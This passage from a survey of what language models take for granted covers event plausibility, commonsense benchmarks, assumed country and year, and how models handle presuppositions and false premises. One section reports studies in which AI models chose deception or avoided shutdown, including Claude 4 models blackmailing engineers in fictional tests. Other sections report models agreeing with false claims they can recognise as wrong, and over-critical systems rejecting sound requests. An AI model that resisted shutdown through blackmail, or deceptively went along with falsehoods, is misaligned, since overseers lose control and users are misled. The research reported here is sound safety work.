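In *Event knowledge in large language models*, Kauf, Ivanova and colleagues (2022) tested models on pairs of sentences that differ only in who does what to whom. They counted how often a model gave the more plausible sentence the higher score. In 128 pairs, swapping the two participants usually produced an impossible event, such as a laptop buying a teacher. In another 129, both participants were people or animals, and the swap usually produced an event that was unlikely but possible, such as a boy tutoring a nanny. The revised paper includes MPT, a 30-billion-parameter model from 2023.

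| | Possible preferred to impossible | Likely preferred to unlikely |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 95% | 77% |
| RoBERTa | 98% | 78% |
| GPT-2 | 95% | 74% |
| GPT-J | 93% | 75% |
| MPT | 97% | 84% |
| People's average ratings | 100% | 95% |

The human score in the middle column is perfect partly because the researchers excluded participants who didn't rate the possible events clearly above the impossible ones. The right-hand column doesn't have this problem, and every model there scored well below people, with MPT doing best. In a wider comparison of seven models that predict each word from the ones before it, scores on the right-hand column's pairs rose steadily with model size.

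Some of the gap comes from the sentences themselves. On a scale from 0 to 1, people rated the possible events 0.78 higher than the impossible ones on average, but the likely events only 0.38 higher than the unlikely ones. A model can also get many of the pairs with an impossible event right by learning that laptops don't buy anything, without knowing much about teachers. Kauf and colleagues found that this distinction between living and lifeless things didn't fully explain the gap.

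Reporting bias is another possible explanation, based on the formula for mentions, $m_k = c\,n_k\,r_k$. Suppose nannies tutor boys 50 times as often as boys tutor nannies, but writers are 20 times as likely to mention a boy tutoring a nanny because it is odd. The text will then mention nannies tutoring boys only two and a half times as often as the reverse. An impossible event never happens, so $n_k$ is zero and, outside fiction and jokes, there is nothing to report. Text should therefore be a better guide to which events are impossible than to which are merely unlikely. Kauf and colleagues mention reporting bias as an obstacle, but their experiment doesn't isolate it from the other explanations.

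The models' preferences also depended on wording. They carried over well from "The teacher bought the laptop" to its passive version, but less well to "The instructor purchased the computer", which describes practically the same event. The average correlation between the models' scores and people's ratings was 0.59 for pairs with an inanimate participant and only 0.17 for the others. A sentence's score reflects both how plausible the event is and how familiar the phrasing is, and comparing paired sentences removes only part of the effect of phrasing.

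### What current models get right

The standard tests of everyday knowledge from 2019 and 2020 are a poor way to judge current models. Their questions have been on the web for years, so a model may have read the answers in training, a problem researchers call contamination. The tests are also flawed. *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, describes work on HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene. Some of its options are ungrammatical, and models often pick the same answer when irrelevant text replaces the scene. In those cases the score measures how natural the options sound.

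To evaluate such tests, Gevers and Daelemans compared HellaSwag and three other old tests with cleaned or reworded versions, using 23 open models of 1 to 72 billion parameters, all much weaker than the current leaders. The new versions mostly ranked the models in the same order as the old ones, except for a rewording of WinoGrande, which asks what an ambiguous word such as "it" refers to. Results on the old tests also correlated more strongly with each other than results on the new versions did, averaging about 0.92 and 0.75 respectively when converted to ordinary correlations.

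These results don't show how much contamination there was. If all the models had memorized the old questions to a similar degree, rewording would lower their scores without changing their ranking. A changed ranking could mean that some models had memorized more than others, or that the rewording had changed what the test measures.

Gevers and Daelemans also tested whether scores on the old tests predict success on other tasks that depend on unstated knowledge. After they allowed for model size and general ability, the scores clearly predicted success on two of eight tasks. One was about characters with false beliefs, and the other was about whether the physical events in a short story make sense. Scores hardly predicted how well a model recognized emotions or sarcasm. A test of social knowledge predicted success on social tasks no better than a test of physical knowledge did. Everyday knowledge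 doesn't seem to be a single ability that one score can measure, at least in models of this size.

Newer tests control contamination better. SimpleBench, for example, keeps its questions private. Its page, *Where Everyday Human Reasoning Still Surpasses Frontier Models*, describes just over 200 multiple-choice questions about time and space, social situations, and misleading wording. OpenAI's o1-preview scored 41.7% in 2024. Claude Fable reached 81.9% in June 2026, according to a newsletter by Doroshenko, and Tabbit reports 86.6% for the model's successor, Claude Fable 5.1, which is above the human average of 83.7%.

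The human figure is uncertain, though, because it comes from only nine people, and according to an earlier version of the site, English speakers could score over 90%. A lead of three points amounts to about six questions. The standard prompt, which the research group Epoch AI reproduces, also includes a statement that the model always picks the most realistic answer. This is a strong hint to use background assumptions, which people don't normally give when they ask a chatbot for help.

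Google DeepMind's *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) focuses on whether models answer very easy questions correctly every time. The researchers wrote new questions that had not appeared online, each with three variations, for a total of 544, some with pictures. They published only about a fifth. In November 2026 the five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When a model had to get all four versions of a question right on every repeated try, the average fell to 85.8%. The best result was 92.4%, which Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, attributes to OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

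These scores probably understate how reliable the models are on easy questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models from earlier in 2026 had got it wrong at least once in four tries. Still, small error rates matter for background assumptions, because a long text relies on many of them. If its errors were independent, a model that applied each of 20 assumptions correctly 97% of the time would apply all 20 correctly only 54% of the time.

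Most of the remaining errors had little to do with what writers leave out. Visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, on tasks such as counting the mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. Elorian's *Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (2026) gives examples where models misjudged what a picture implies. Shown a library shelf with gaps, three recent models answered on every attempt that two more books wouldn't fit. Only 16 of DeepMind's 544 questions tested everyday physics, such as gravity or the fact that things still exist when nobody can see them. That is too few to tell whether models still have a gap in this area.

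The rise in models' scores since 2020 is hard to reconcile with some researchers' view that the gap in physical knowledge is permanent. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026) calls such failures fundamental because people learn how objects behave by handling them, while models learn from text. But the advanced models that the survey names for their weaknesses in physics are older ones, o1 and o3-mini. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported results from a preview of a test of how well language models understand, plan and act in the real world. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 79 and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 75, and the testers were already preparing harder tasks. Such results are evidence against a low limit on what models can learn without a body, though they don't show that text alone is enough, since current models have also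 had images and much additional training.

When models still get text questions wrong, the cause may not be a lack of knowledge. *BrainBench* (2026) tested eight leading models in March 2026 on 100 questions that people find trivially easy, divided into 20 types of likely mistake. The best model got 80.3% right, and the average on the hardest types was 40%. The paper's explanation is that the models know the relevant facts but rely on rules of thumb that usually work but fail here. Total scores can't confirm this, because a model that lacked the facts could make the same mistakes.

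## The period, culture and author that models take for granted

A British accountant who writes that the tax year ends in April doesn't specify the country, because she expects British readers. An American newspaper can write "the president" without naming the country for the same reason. What people leave out depends on where they live, when they write and who they write for, so there is no single human background for a model to absorb. When a user gives no hint of which background applies, the model falls back on assumptions that come mostly from the people who wrote most of its training text.

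### Which country a model assumes

Researchers can look for cultural defaults by giving a model questions from an opinion survey and comparing its answers with those of people in different countries. *Should LLMs be WEIRD?* (2025) uses the World Values Survey, which covers 66 countries. "WEIRD" stands for Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic, though these traits don't always go together. Japan, for example, scores high on the WEIRD scale without being Western. A drawback of using values surveys is that no single answer can match every country, so a mismatch with one of them reveals little about where the model assumes the user is.

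Factual questions can reveal this more directly. "What is the emergency phone number?" has no answer until someone assumes a country. Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues (2026), in *Location Not Found*, collected 44 such questions, had translators put them into 12 languages, and listed the correct answers for 49 places where people speak those languages. They then gave the questions to 32 models without further instructions. For the 11 languages other than English, they compared how often the US answer appeared with how often it would be correct by coincidence:

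$$B_{US}=P_{\text{obs}}(\text{US answer})-P_{\text{exp}}(\text{US answer})$$

The second term is needed because other countries sometimes share the US answer. For example, the drinking age is also 21 in Indonesia. Such coincidences would produce the US answer 26% of the time, but it appeared in 50% of responses, so the average bias was 0.24. The bias ranged from about zero for Falcon 3 to 0.42 for Grok 4.

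These figures make the models seem more American than they were, because a response counted even if it gave the US answer alongside the right one. This happened in 17.5% of responses. One model, asked in Korean for the international dialing code, listed the codes for Korea, the US and Japan. In another 8.7%, the model gave an answer that is correct in the US but for only some of the language's speakers. For example, 911 is the right answer to a question in Spanish if the person is in Mexico, but not if they are in Spain. Only 6.5% of responses replaced the local facts altogether. In one of these, a model answered a French question about when the constitution was signed with September 17, 1787. So the language of the prompt usually brought out local facts, but it often didn't remove the American ones.

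A language also leaves several countries open, and the models favored some over others. For each place $c$, Mor-Lan and colleagues divided its share of the models' matching answers by its share of the answers in the dataset:

$$B_R(c)=\frac{P_{\text{obs}}(c)}{P_{\text{exp}}(c)}$$

In Spanish, this ratio was above 1 for the US, Spain, Mexico and Argentina, and below 1 for Honduras, Bolivia, Nicaragua and El Salvador. A place with ten times as many speakers scored about 0.19 higher. The logarithm of the number of speakers explained 41% of the variation between places. Much of the rest may come from how much text people in each place publish.

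Mor-Lan and colleagues also compared open models before and after instruction tuning, the later training that teaches a model to follow requests. The tuned models were more biased towards the US but usually treated the countries that share a language more evenly. They also listed more answers per question, and the models whose lists grew most had the largest increases in US bias (a correlation of 0.95). Part of this is built into the measure, since a longer list has more chances to include the US, but the models regularly added the US when they could have added any country.

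Models' assumptions about the default user are only partly American, however. Miao, Zhu and Shwartz (2026), in *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding*, showed models pictures and asked for a temperature, a distance, a speed, a room's size or a price. When asked to guess the user's country without any clue about the user, the models mostly declined. They named the US more often than any other country, and one version of the Chinese model Qwen named it 94% of the time. Yet the models mostly answered the questions about the pictures in metric units, though they gave prices in dollars.

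Word counts explain why models default to US dollars better than they explain why models default to metric units. In the web text that Miao and colleagues searched, "USD" appeared about twice as often as the terms for all the other currencies in the test combined, but about 70% of mentions of speed used imperial units. A model may therefore learn each default separately rather than derive them all from one imagined user.

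Some results suggest defaults other than the US. Miao and colleagues also asked for vaguer descriptions, such as whether a picture showed afternoon or evening. Qwen changed its answers least when the user was from China or Israel and most when the user was from the US. The differences were a few percentage points and the uncertainty was large, so this is weak evidence that a Chinese company's model has Chinese defaults. *CulTrace* (2025), which examines models' internal representations, found that a small Llama model wrongly defaulted to Japan and a small Gemma model to the US. In *Metaphors We Compute By* (2026), when no culture was specified, models' metaphors for time, death and freedom tended to resemble the ones they wrote for the US, but their metaphors for family did not.

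### Which year a model assumes

A model's training text stops at a cutoff date, often many months before anyone uses the model. Most of the text is much older than the cutoff, and each page was written as if its own date were the present. People also keep writing about a year long after it ends, so the last months before the cutoff get less coverage than they eventually will. In samples of the pretraining text for OLMo2, an open model with a cutoff of December 2023, the most common year in phrases of the form "In [year]" was 2008 for the first stage of pretraining and 2010 for the second.

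Verb tense is a better clue to the present than the number of mentions. van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, gave models the words "In 1960 there", "In 2030 there" and so on, and compared the probabilities of past and non-past verbs. They took the assumed year to be the first one for which the past tense was less likely:

$$y^*=\min\{\,y : p_y(\text{was, were})<p_y(\text{is, are, will})\,\}$$

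Across 13 models that had not yet had any chatbot training, the year the models assumed it was differed from the year of their training cutoff by about ten months on average. Eight models assumed a year that was too early, four assumed the correct year and one assumed a year that was too late. The models didn't need sentences stating the current year to learn this, because writers' tenses depend on when they are writing. When OLMo2 moved to the second stage of its training text, the assumed year of its smaller version changed from 2021 to 2023, and the tenses in the text shifted in the same direction.

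Before chatbot training, OLMo2 did not answer consistently when researchers asked it directly what year it was. The smaller version's answers to ten differently worded requests averaged 2011, with a typical spread of 15 years. After its developers fine-tuned it on conversations, it answered 2023 to all ten. Word choice can also suggest a period. Fine-tuning on outdated bird names led one model to behave as if it were in the 19th century.

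If a model's training data ends before 2026, any text in it about the events of that year was a forecast, a plan or fiction. The model therefore has some statistical reason to treat a real news story from 2026 as one of these, and it may fail to recognize that the year is 2026.

In November 2025, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried Google's Gemini 3 a day before its release, and it denied that the year was 2025, according to Storyboard18's *Google's Gemini 3 fell into 'temporal shock'* (2025). Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* adds that the model's pretraining data ended in 2024 and that it had no internet connection at first. Its replies accused Karpathy of trickery, then apologized once it could look things up online.

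A model with internet access can still treat the current date as part of a test. In *Gemini's Hypothetical Present*, a blog post from February 2026, Jeff Kaufman quotes the reasoning that Gemini 3 Pro produced before its answers. In one case, the reasoning mentioned that the prompt gave the date as February 12, 2026, but treated this as a sign of a test and described the search results as "almost certainly simulated". Kaufman found that the final answers were nearly always reasonable, so the main problem was wasted effort.

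The same assumption can also produce a wrong answer. In *Can't get AI studio to think today is NOT the future :-)*, a user named raoul showed a Google model a picture of a log with a 2026 date, and the model concluded that the log had a bug. These are individual cases, so they don't show how often such mistakes occur or whether Google's newer models still make them.

### What a model assumes about AI

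Training text also includes a great deal about AI, from science fiction about murderous computers to research papers on how an AI system might deceive its developers. Developers usually tell a chatbot that it is an AI assistant, so a model might base its behavior partly on what AI systems do in these texts.

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested this by varying the text about AI in the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. The researchers trained one model on ordinary text. For another, they removed most documents about AI, about 9% of the total. They trained two more on the ordinary text plus invented documents, which made up about 1% of their training. One set of invented documents showed AI systems in high-stakes situations choosing harmful actions, such as deceiving people or avoiding shutdown, while the other showed them considering such actions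 but choosing good ones.

The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and had it choose between a good and a harmful action in thousands of scenarios. The table shows how often the models chose the harmful action before any chatbot training.

| Text about AI | Scenarios matching the invented documents | New scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
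| Extra examples of harmful AI | 51% | 40% |
| Extra examples of good AI | 9% | 6% |

The difference between the first two rows suggests that ordinary text about AI makes models more likely to choose harmful actions. The good examples had a much larger effect, which carried over to scenarios the documents didn't cover. The harmful examples had a small effect that didn't carry over, perhaps because ordinary text already contains plenty of them. Adding the good examples only in the last 1% of training worked at least as well at this stage. But the models are small, the researchers trained only one of each kind, and choosing an option from a list is very different from carrying it out.

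Anthropic found signs of the same influence in a much larger model. In earlier fictional tests, its Claude 4 models had sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) attribute this largely to a gap in the models' later training. The training meant to make the models helpful and harmless consisted almost entirely of chats, but the tests gave them tools and a task. They believe the models, in this unfamiliar situation, treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and acted as they had learned that AIs act in such stories. Claude Sonnet 4 also behaved worse in another such test when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude, which supports this explanation.

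The researchers also trained on invented documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's description of how Claude should behave) and on stories about admirable AI systems. Training on both cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, even though the stories weren't specifically about blackmail. This shows that such documents can change the behavior, but not that science fiction caused it, because good examples could help whatever the original cause was.

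### How far instructions and later training change the defaults

Defaults matter more because people can't easily override them. A user can name a country, a developer can put the date in the prompt, and later training can teach a model how an AI assistant should behave, but these methods only work to some extent.

*The Culture Within* (2026) tested Llama, Gemma and Qwen models on how people in 75 countries behave in everyday situations. Naming the country raised the share of open-ended answers that fit the local culture by 14.5 to 22.8 percentage points, but the share still reached only 58% to 75%. The models were right 76% to 87% of the time when they chose from a list of options, so multiple-choice tests overstate how well they adapt to a culture.

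Stating the local custom in the prompt isn't always enough either. For countries outside the English-speaking world, the models followed the stated custom 88% to 92% of the time when the prompt named the country, but only 61% to 67% of the time when it didn't. Naming the country seems to help models follow a custom that differs from the default.

In experiments by Mor-Lan and colleagues, models sometimes gave the US answer even when the question named another country. Among models that answered more than 70% of these questions correctly, the more accurate ones tended to give the US answer in a larger share of their errors. This suggests that American errors are among the last to disappear, but it doesn't mean that better models made more of them overall.

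Users often reveal their country without naming it, for example by mentioning that they bought a thermometer from the French retailer Fnac. In experiments by Miao and colleagues, the best models identified the country about 80% of the time from one such hint and almost always from two, but they were much slower to switch to that country's units. When the prompt told them to work out the user's background before answering, they chose the right units at least as often as they had identified the country, so they had the necessary knowledge but had failed to apply it. Miao and colleagues tested mainly small, inexpensive models. Larger ones had a smaller gap between identifying the country and using its units when prompted this way, so the leading models probably do better.

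Changing the date in a prompt can change the year a model gives when asked without changing its verb tenses to match. Van Adrichem and colleagues fine-tuned the smaller OLMo2 with a prompt that stated the current year, then changed that year to every value from 1900 to 2250. The model gave the new year when asked 94.6% of the time, but its verb tenses matched the new year only 1.7% of the time. The second figure would be higher in normal use, because most of these years are far from the present. When the prompt gave the year as 2029, the model's tenses shifted to 2029, but when it gave 2041, they shifted only to 2024.

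Among the newer models, Qwen3.5 with 27 billion parameters did best. It always stated the year correctly and used tenses that matched that year 53% of the time. Larger models weren't consistently better. Fine-tuning OLMo2 on conversations in which every year had been shifted changed the stated year accurately, but it moved the tenses to the right year in only one of eight cases. Editing the model's parameters directly could change either the stated year or the tenses, but not both at once. A model that gives the right date when asked may therefore still write about last year's election as if it hadn't happened yet.

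Developers have run into similar trouble. In February 2026, a user of the coding tool Cursor reported that it kept giving the year as 2025. In *Today is the Wrong Year* (2026), a reply apparently from Cursor's staff describes the problem as "quite baked into the model itself" and reports that changing the prompt had mixed results.

The evidence on how later training affects assumptions about AI is mixed. Tice and colleagues gave all four models the same chatbot training and then prompted them to be helpful, honest and harmless. The model trained on ordinary text still chose harmful actions 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the one trained on extra examples of good AI. But the model trained on extra examples of harmful AI now did better than the ordinary one, the opposite of what its training text would suggest.

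OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) trained a model about the size of o4-mini on the same invented documents. The good and harmful documents had the expected effects, though smaller, on questions like those of Tice and colleagues. These effects mostly faded in more realistic tests after the model had learned to reason through problems. In chats, the model generally behaved at least as well with either set of documents as with none, and in tasks with tools neither set made a clear difference overall. OpenAI suggests the documents may have helped by making AI behavior a more prominent topic, whether the AI systems in them behaved well or badly. It deliberately left out safety training, so the results don't show how a finished chatbot would behave.

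Kutasov and colleagues, by contrast, found that the benefits of their documents lasted through later reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. Their documents described Claude's own character and values, while OpenAI's were about AI systems in general, which may explain part of the difference. In related Anthropic experiments, fine-tuning worked better when the model was first trained on documents about how a model should behave. This held at every amount tested, from 1,250 to 80,000 examples.

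Such documents are much less effective when even a little of the later training conflicts with them. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) invented a world in which AI dispatchers assign crews to trading voyages. They trained a model on 190 million tokens about dispatchers who follow a charter of fair rules, then fine-tuned it on 8,192 decisions in which the charter's choice was also the most profitable. When the charter and profit later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. The researchers then repeated the fine-tuning with 2% of the decisions (164) replaced by ones that put profit ahead of the charter, and the resulting model followed the charter only 13% of the time. In conversation, both models described and endorsed the charter about equally, so a developer who only asked them about it would not have noticed the difference.

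## How models handle presuppositions in a user's sentence

A user's wording often reveals what the user takes for granted. "My dog", for example, presupposes that the user has a dog. Presuppositions like this should be easier for a model to handle than the assumption that dogs need exercise, which no word signals, but the model still has to notice them. Lachenmaier, Sieker and Zarrieß (2025), in *Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know*, give the example of Peter, who thinks that France has a king and asks Mary how old "the king of France" is. Peter never states his belief, so Mary has to infer it from that phrase.

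A reader must also work out whether a presupposition still holds when it appears inside a question or a longer sentence. When it does, linguists call this projection. "Is my dog ill?" still presupposes that the speaker has a dog, but "If Theo has a wife, his wife hates sonnets" doesn't presuppose that Theo has a wife, because the "if" clause leaves that open.

Once listeners know what the speaker assumes, they can accept it or object. Accepting a presupposition that wasn't yet common ground, usually without comment, is called accommodation. Bob does this when Alice first mentions the sister she has to pick up at the airport. But Mary should object that France has no king. If she just answers "65", Peter will think she also believes France has a king.

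### Does Theo have a wife?

People who hear "If Theo hates sonnets, so does his wife" normally conclude that Theo has a wife. Some influential theories predict a weaker conclusion. They hold that a listener first supposes that Theo hates sonnets and only then interprets "his wife", so the wife has to exist only under that supposition. In general, these theories predict that if $B$ presupposes $p$, then "If $A$, then $B$" presupposes only $A\rightarrow p$. Here that means "If Theo hates sonnets, he has a wife", which is an odd thing to take for granted. Linguists call this mismatch the proviso problem and haven't agreed on a solution.

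The two conclusions are compatible, since anyone who believes that Theo has a wife can also accept the conditional. Some theorists therefore hold that listeners start from the conditional and strengthen it when they accommodate. They then have to explain why listeners don't always do so. "If John is a scuba diver, he'll bring his wetsuit" doesn't commit anyone to the view that John owns a wetsuit, because he may not dive. One proposal is that listeners compare two probabilities, where $c$ is what they already know:

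$$P(p\mid A,c)\quad\text{and}\quad P(p\mid c)$$

Listeners keep the condition about diving because diving makes owning a wetsuit much more likely, but they drop the condition about hating sonnets because it has no bearing on whether Theo is married.

*Do Language Models Know Theo Has a Wife?* (Azin, Dumitrescu and colleagues, March 2026) tested models on the problem. The models read a conditional and a second sentence, such as "Theo has a wife", and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. The paper treated "follows" as the human answer and "neither" as the one theory predicts. The test used about 8,500 pairs, made by varying an initial 900. It covered RoBERTa and DeBERTa, which had already been trained to judge such pairs, and versions of Llama and Gemma with about a billion parameters.

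The human answer to every original pair was "follows". RoBERTa and DeBERTa gave that answer every time, Llama gave it 74% to 86% of the time, and Gemma did poorly. But a model that always answered "follows" would also have scored 100%. Changing the phrase that carries the presupposition gave a better test. "If Nadia attends the conference, she'll never watch Star Wars again" implies that Nadia has seen *Star Wars*, but the same sentence about *Titanic* doesn't. Before any fine-tuning on conditionals, the models recognized only 24% to 52% of such changes. After fine-tuning, all four scored below 4% on the altered sentences with "again", though Llama exceeded 80% on one set with words like "his". The models mostly seem to have reacted to the pattern of the sentence and ignored which film it named. They are tiny by current standards, so a current chatbot might well not make this mistake.

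In *Presupposition and Reasoning in Conditionals*, published in May 2026, Azin, Yu and colleagues recruited 128 native English speakers and kept the 120 who passed two attention checks. Participants read 90 conditionals and rated how likely each presupposition was to be true, from 0 to 7. The conditions varied in how relevant they were to the presupposition. For example, saying that someone will bring "her wetsuit" presupposes that she has one, and the condition could be that she dives (relevant), likes swimming (somewhat relevant) or likes coffee (irrelevant). Some participants also read a line of background, such as that the person was from Toronto.

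If listeners drop irrelevant conditions, they should be most confident that the woman who likes coffee has a wetsuit. But people gave lower ratings when the condition was irrelevant, and in those cases relied mainly on how common the thing is. Background information hardly affected the clearest cases, which averaged 5.34 without it and 5.38 with it, but it led people to rate somewhat relevant conditions below relevant ones. These results don't refute the proposal, because the scale measures confidence, not which reading a person chose. People may also have doubted a sentence that connects coffee with wetsuits simply because it is strange.

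GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, by contrast, gave their highest average ratings when the condition was irrelevant. A small Qwen model's ratings matched people's most closely, with a correlation of 0.25 without background and 0.38 with it, while GPT-5's showed no significant correlation. The models also had to give reasons, which Claude Haiku 4 checked against more than 50 yes-or-no questions based on linguistic theory. The ranking was nearly reversed on this measure. With background, GPT-5 satisfied 63% of the criteria and Gemini 61%, compared with 41% for a small Llama model and 39% for Qwen, the lowest score.

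GPT-5 gave the same rating, 6, to a sentence saying that Jack brings his wetsuit if he is a diver and to one saying that Sara brings hers if she likes coffee. Its explanation relied on the possessive and on what people generally own, and left out whether the condition mattered. Azin and colleagues see this as reliance on surface cues. But the instructions were to assume that the speaker was honest and reliable, and such a speaker wouldn't normally mention Sara's wetsuit unless she had one. The researchers also acknowledge that their checklist may not describe how people interpret these sentences, and that a model's stated reasons may not be what produced its rating.

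### Questions that take something untrue for granted

The conditionals tested whether models recognize a presupposition. Other tests use questions that presuppose something false, which a good answer has to correct. *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi, 2026) uses queries based on about 13,000 claims about health, science and general knowledge, some true and some false. Each claim has five versions of the query, ranging from a neutral question to a demand for an article with evidence that the claim is true.

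In December 2025, the researchers compared models with and without step-by-step reasoning. Reasoning raised overall accuracy by 2 to 11 percentage points, but the reasoning models still failed to challenge 26% to 42% of false claims. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best and the small open model GPT-OSS 20B did worst. All the models agreed more often when the user stated the claim more firmly, and at the most insistent level they left 37% to 70% of false claims unchallenged. Part of that increase may come from models following the request for a supporting article, because the last two versions of the prompt change the task as well as the strength of the presupposition.

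*Cancer-Myth* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tests models on 585 medical questions that contain false presuppositions. In one, someone asks how an uncle with colorectal cancer can manage social situations with a permanent colostomy bag. Many patients never need a permanent bag, and an answer that gave only practical tips would leave the family's mistaken assumption in place. GPT-5 fully corrected the false presupposition in 42.1% of the questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 41.4% and the older GPT-4o in only 5.8%. These figures are lower than they would be for ordinary patients' questions, because the researchers kept only questions that one of three earlier models had answered without addressing the error.

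In *MedRedFlag*, Sambara, Mishra and colleagues (2026) used real questions from a Reddit forum, choosing ones where doctors had corrected the patient instead of answering as asked. They recorded whether a model addressed any false assumption, and separately whether it still gave the advice the patient wanted. In a further test, they listed the false assumptions in the prompt. The table gives the results for 100 questions.

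| Model | Addressed a false assumption | Still gave the requested advice | Still gave it when told what was false |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 88% | 73% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78% | 60% | 33% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 50% | 74% | 39% |
| MedGemma 27B | 71% | 74% | 40% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 72% | 80% | 49% |

In an example based on a real case, a woman with diabetes asked how to remove a splinter from her red toe. GPT-5 warned her not to do it herself if the toe was red, then explained how. In three of ten GPT-5 answers that physicians examined, the correction of the user's assumption took up 5% of the text or less. Patients could easily miss it, though the study didn't test how they read the answers.

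### Not knowing, and knowing but going along

A model that answers Peter's question with "65" may lack the information that France has no king, or it may be able to say that there is no king and still answer as if there were one. To separate these cases, Lachenmaier and colleagues asked models about the positions of German parties in three ways. Two questions asked directly, one whether a party held a position and the other whether it didn't. The third presupposed the wrong answer, as in "Did the voters discover that the party is in favor of this?"

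GPT-4o accepted the false presupposition in 41% of its answers, rejected it in 38%, and was unclear in the rest. Lack of knowledge explained some of the failures to reject it, but even where GPT-4o had answered all six direct questions correctly, it rejected the false version on all three tries only 53% of the time. The direct questions are also an imperfect measure of knowledge. GPT-4o was right 90% of the time when the correct answer was yes and 64% when it was no, so a preference for agreeing affected those answers too.

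*When helpfulness backfires* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2025) tested models with requests that falsely presupposed that two names for the same drug referred to different drugs. For example, a request might ask the model to explain why acetaminophen is safer than Tylenol. The models could match such names almost perfectly, yet GPT-4 and GPT-4o complied with all 50 requests. When the prompt allowed them to refuse and reminded them to recall the facts first, they rejected 94% and gave the right reason.

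Newer models show a similar gap. The 2026 paper *Understanding, Predicting, and Steering LLM Behavior via Representational Effective Theory* tested two models on 6,914 false presuppositions. The models picked the true statement over the false one more than 98% of the time, and more than 95% of the time even in conversations where they gave in immediately. Choosing between two statements is easier than spotting an error unprompted, so these results don't prove that the models noticed the error during the conversation.

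Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, found that in twelve open models, the same few components carried a signal that a statement was wrong, whether the model was simply judging the statement or a user was pressing it to agree. Switching these components off in a small Gemma model raised its rate of agreement with false beliefs from 28% to 81% but hardly changed its factual accuracy. The components evidently helped the model disagree with false beliefs but did not store its factual knowledge.

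It is less clear why models accept false presuppositions. Lachenmaier and colleagues compare this to the way people avoid embarrassing one another. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) raises the possibility that models are swayed by any claim in the prompt, whoever makes it. Searching can make this worse if the model looks for material that fits the user's version of events. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026), Gemini 3 Pro accepted 20% of false premises about the news and GPT-5 accepted 64%.

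### When going along is right

Bob would be a tiresome colleague if he asked Alice to prove that she had a sister. Most presuppositions are true, and conversation depends on people accepting them. Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026), in *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, read 100 questions that people had put to chatbots and found a false presupposition in only about 13%. They then tested methods for catching false presuppositions on questions with and without them. Methods that caught more false presuppositions usually rejected more true ones as well. The researchers combined the two average scores according to how common each kind of question is:

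$$V=0.13\,V_{\text{false}}+0.87\,V_{\text{true}}$$

By this measure, simply answering the question worked best. Asking the model first whether the question contained a false presupposition worked worst.

The main weakness was checking the facts. On presuppositions built from an online database, Gemini 3 Flash with web search rejected 94% of the false ones but accepted only 76% of the true ones. If 13% of a user's presuppositions were false and the model objected to every one it didn't accept, more than six in ten of its objections would be mistaken. It did much worse on the cancer questions, accepting only 31% of true presuppositions even with web search. But those questions were unusually hard, because they came from the *Cancer-Myth* collection of questions that models had wrongly flagged as containing a false presupposition.

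Attempts to make models more critical have also led them to reject sound questions and reasonable requests. Zhu and colleagues added a monitor for mistaken assumptions to a system of cooperating GPT-4o agents. The system's score on false presuppositions rose from 2% to 81%, but it also objected to 65% of the sound questions. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o mini on 300 illogical requests. The model then refused all 100 new illogical requests about cancer drugs. They report that the training didn't make it refuse too much, but it complied with only 15 of 20 reasonable requests.

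The weighted score has a limitation of its own, because it treats every error as equally costly. Suppose a model thinks a presupposition is false with probability $q$. Objecting is worthwhile if

$$q\,C_{\text{miss}}>(1-q)\,C_{\text{needless}}$$

where $C_{\text{miss}}$ is the cost of leaving a false presupposition uncorrected and $C_{\text{needless}}$ is the cost of challenging a true one. If a miss is ten times as costly, the model should object whenever $q$ is above about 9%. That might suit a question about an infected toe, but it would be maddening in a conversation about films.

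It also matters whether the user is likely to know if a presupposition is true. Just as Alice knows whether she has a sister, the woman with the splinter knows that she has diabetes and that her toe is red, so a chatbot has little reason to question either. She is much less likely to know whether it is safe to dig the splinter out at home.

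## Unstated constraints that models miss or wrongly apply

In February 2026, a Mastodon user told four leading chatbots about wanting to wash a car and asked, "The car wash is 50 meters away. Should I walk or drive?" All four recommended walking, which would leave the car at home, as Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recount in *The Model Says Walk*. The words "my car" in the user's message presuppose that the user has a car, but no word signals that the car has to make the trip. That requirement is a hidden constraint, an unstated condition that determines which answer or action is correct. The question spread quickly, and IBM's *The viral "car wash" LLM challenge* describes how AI skeptics cited the answers as proof that the technology isn't very intelligent.

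### Fifty-three models and ten thousand people

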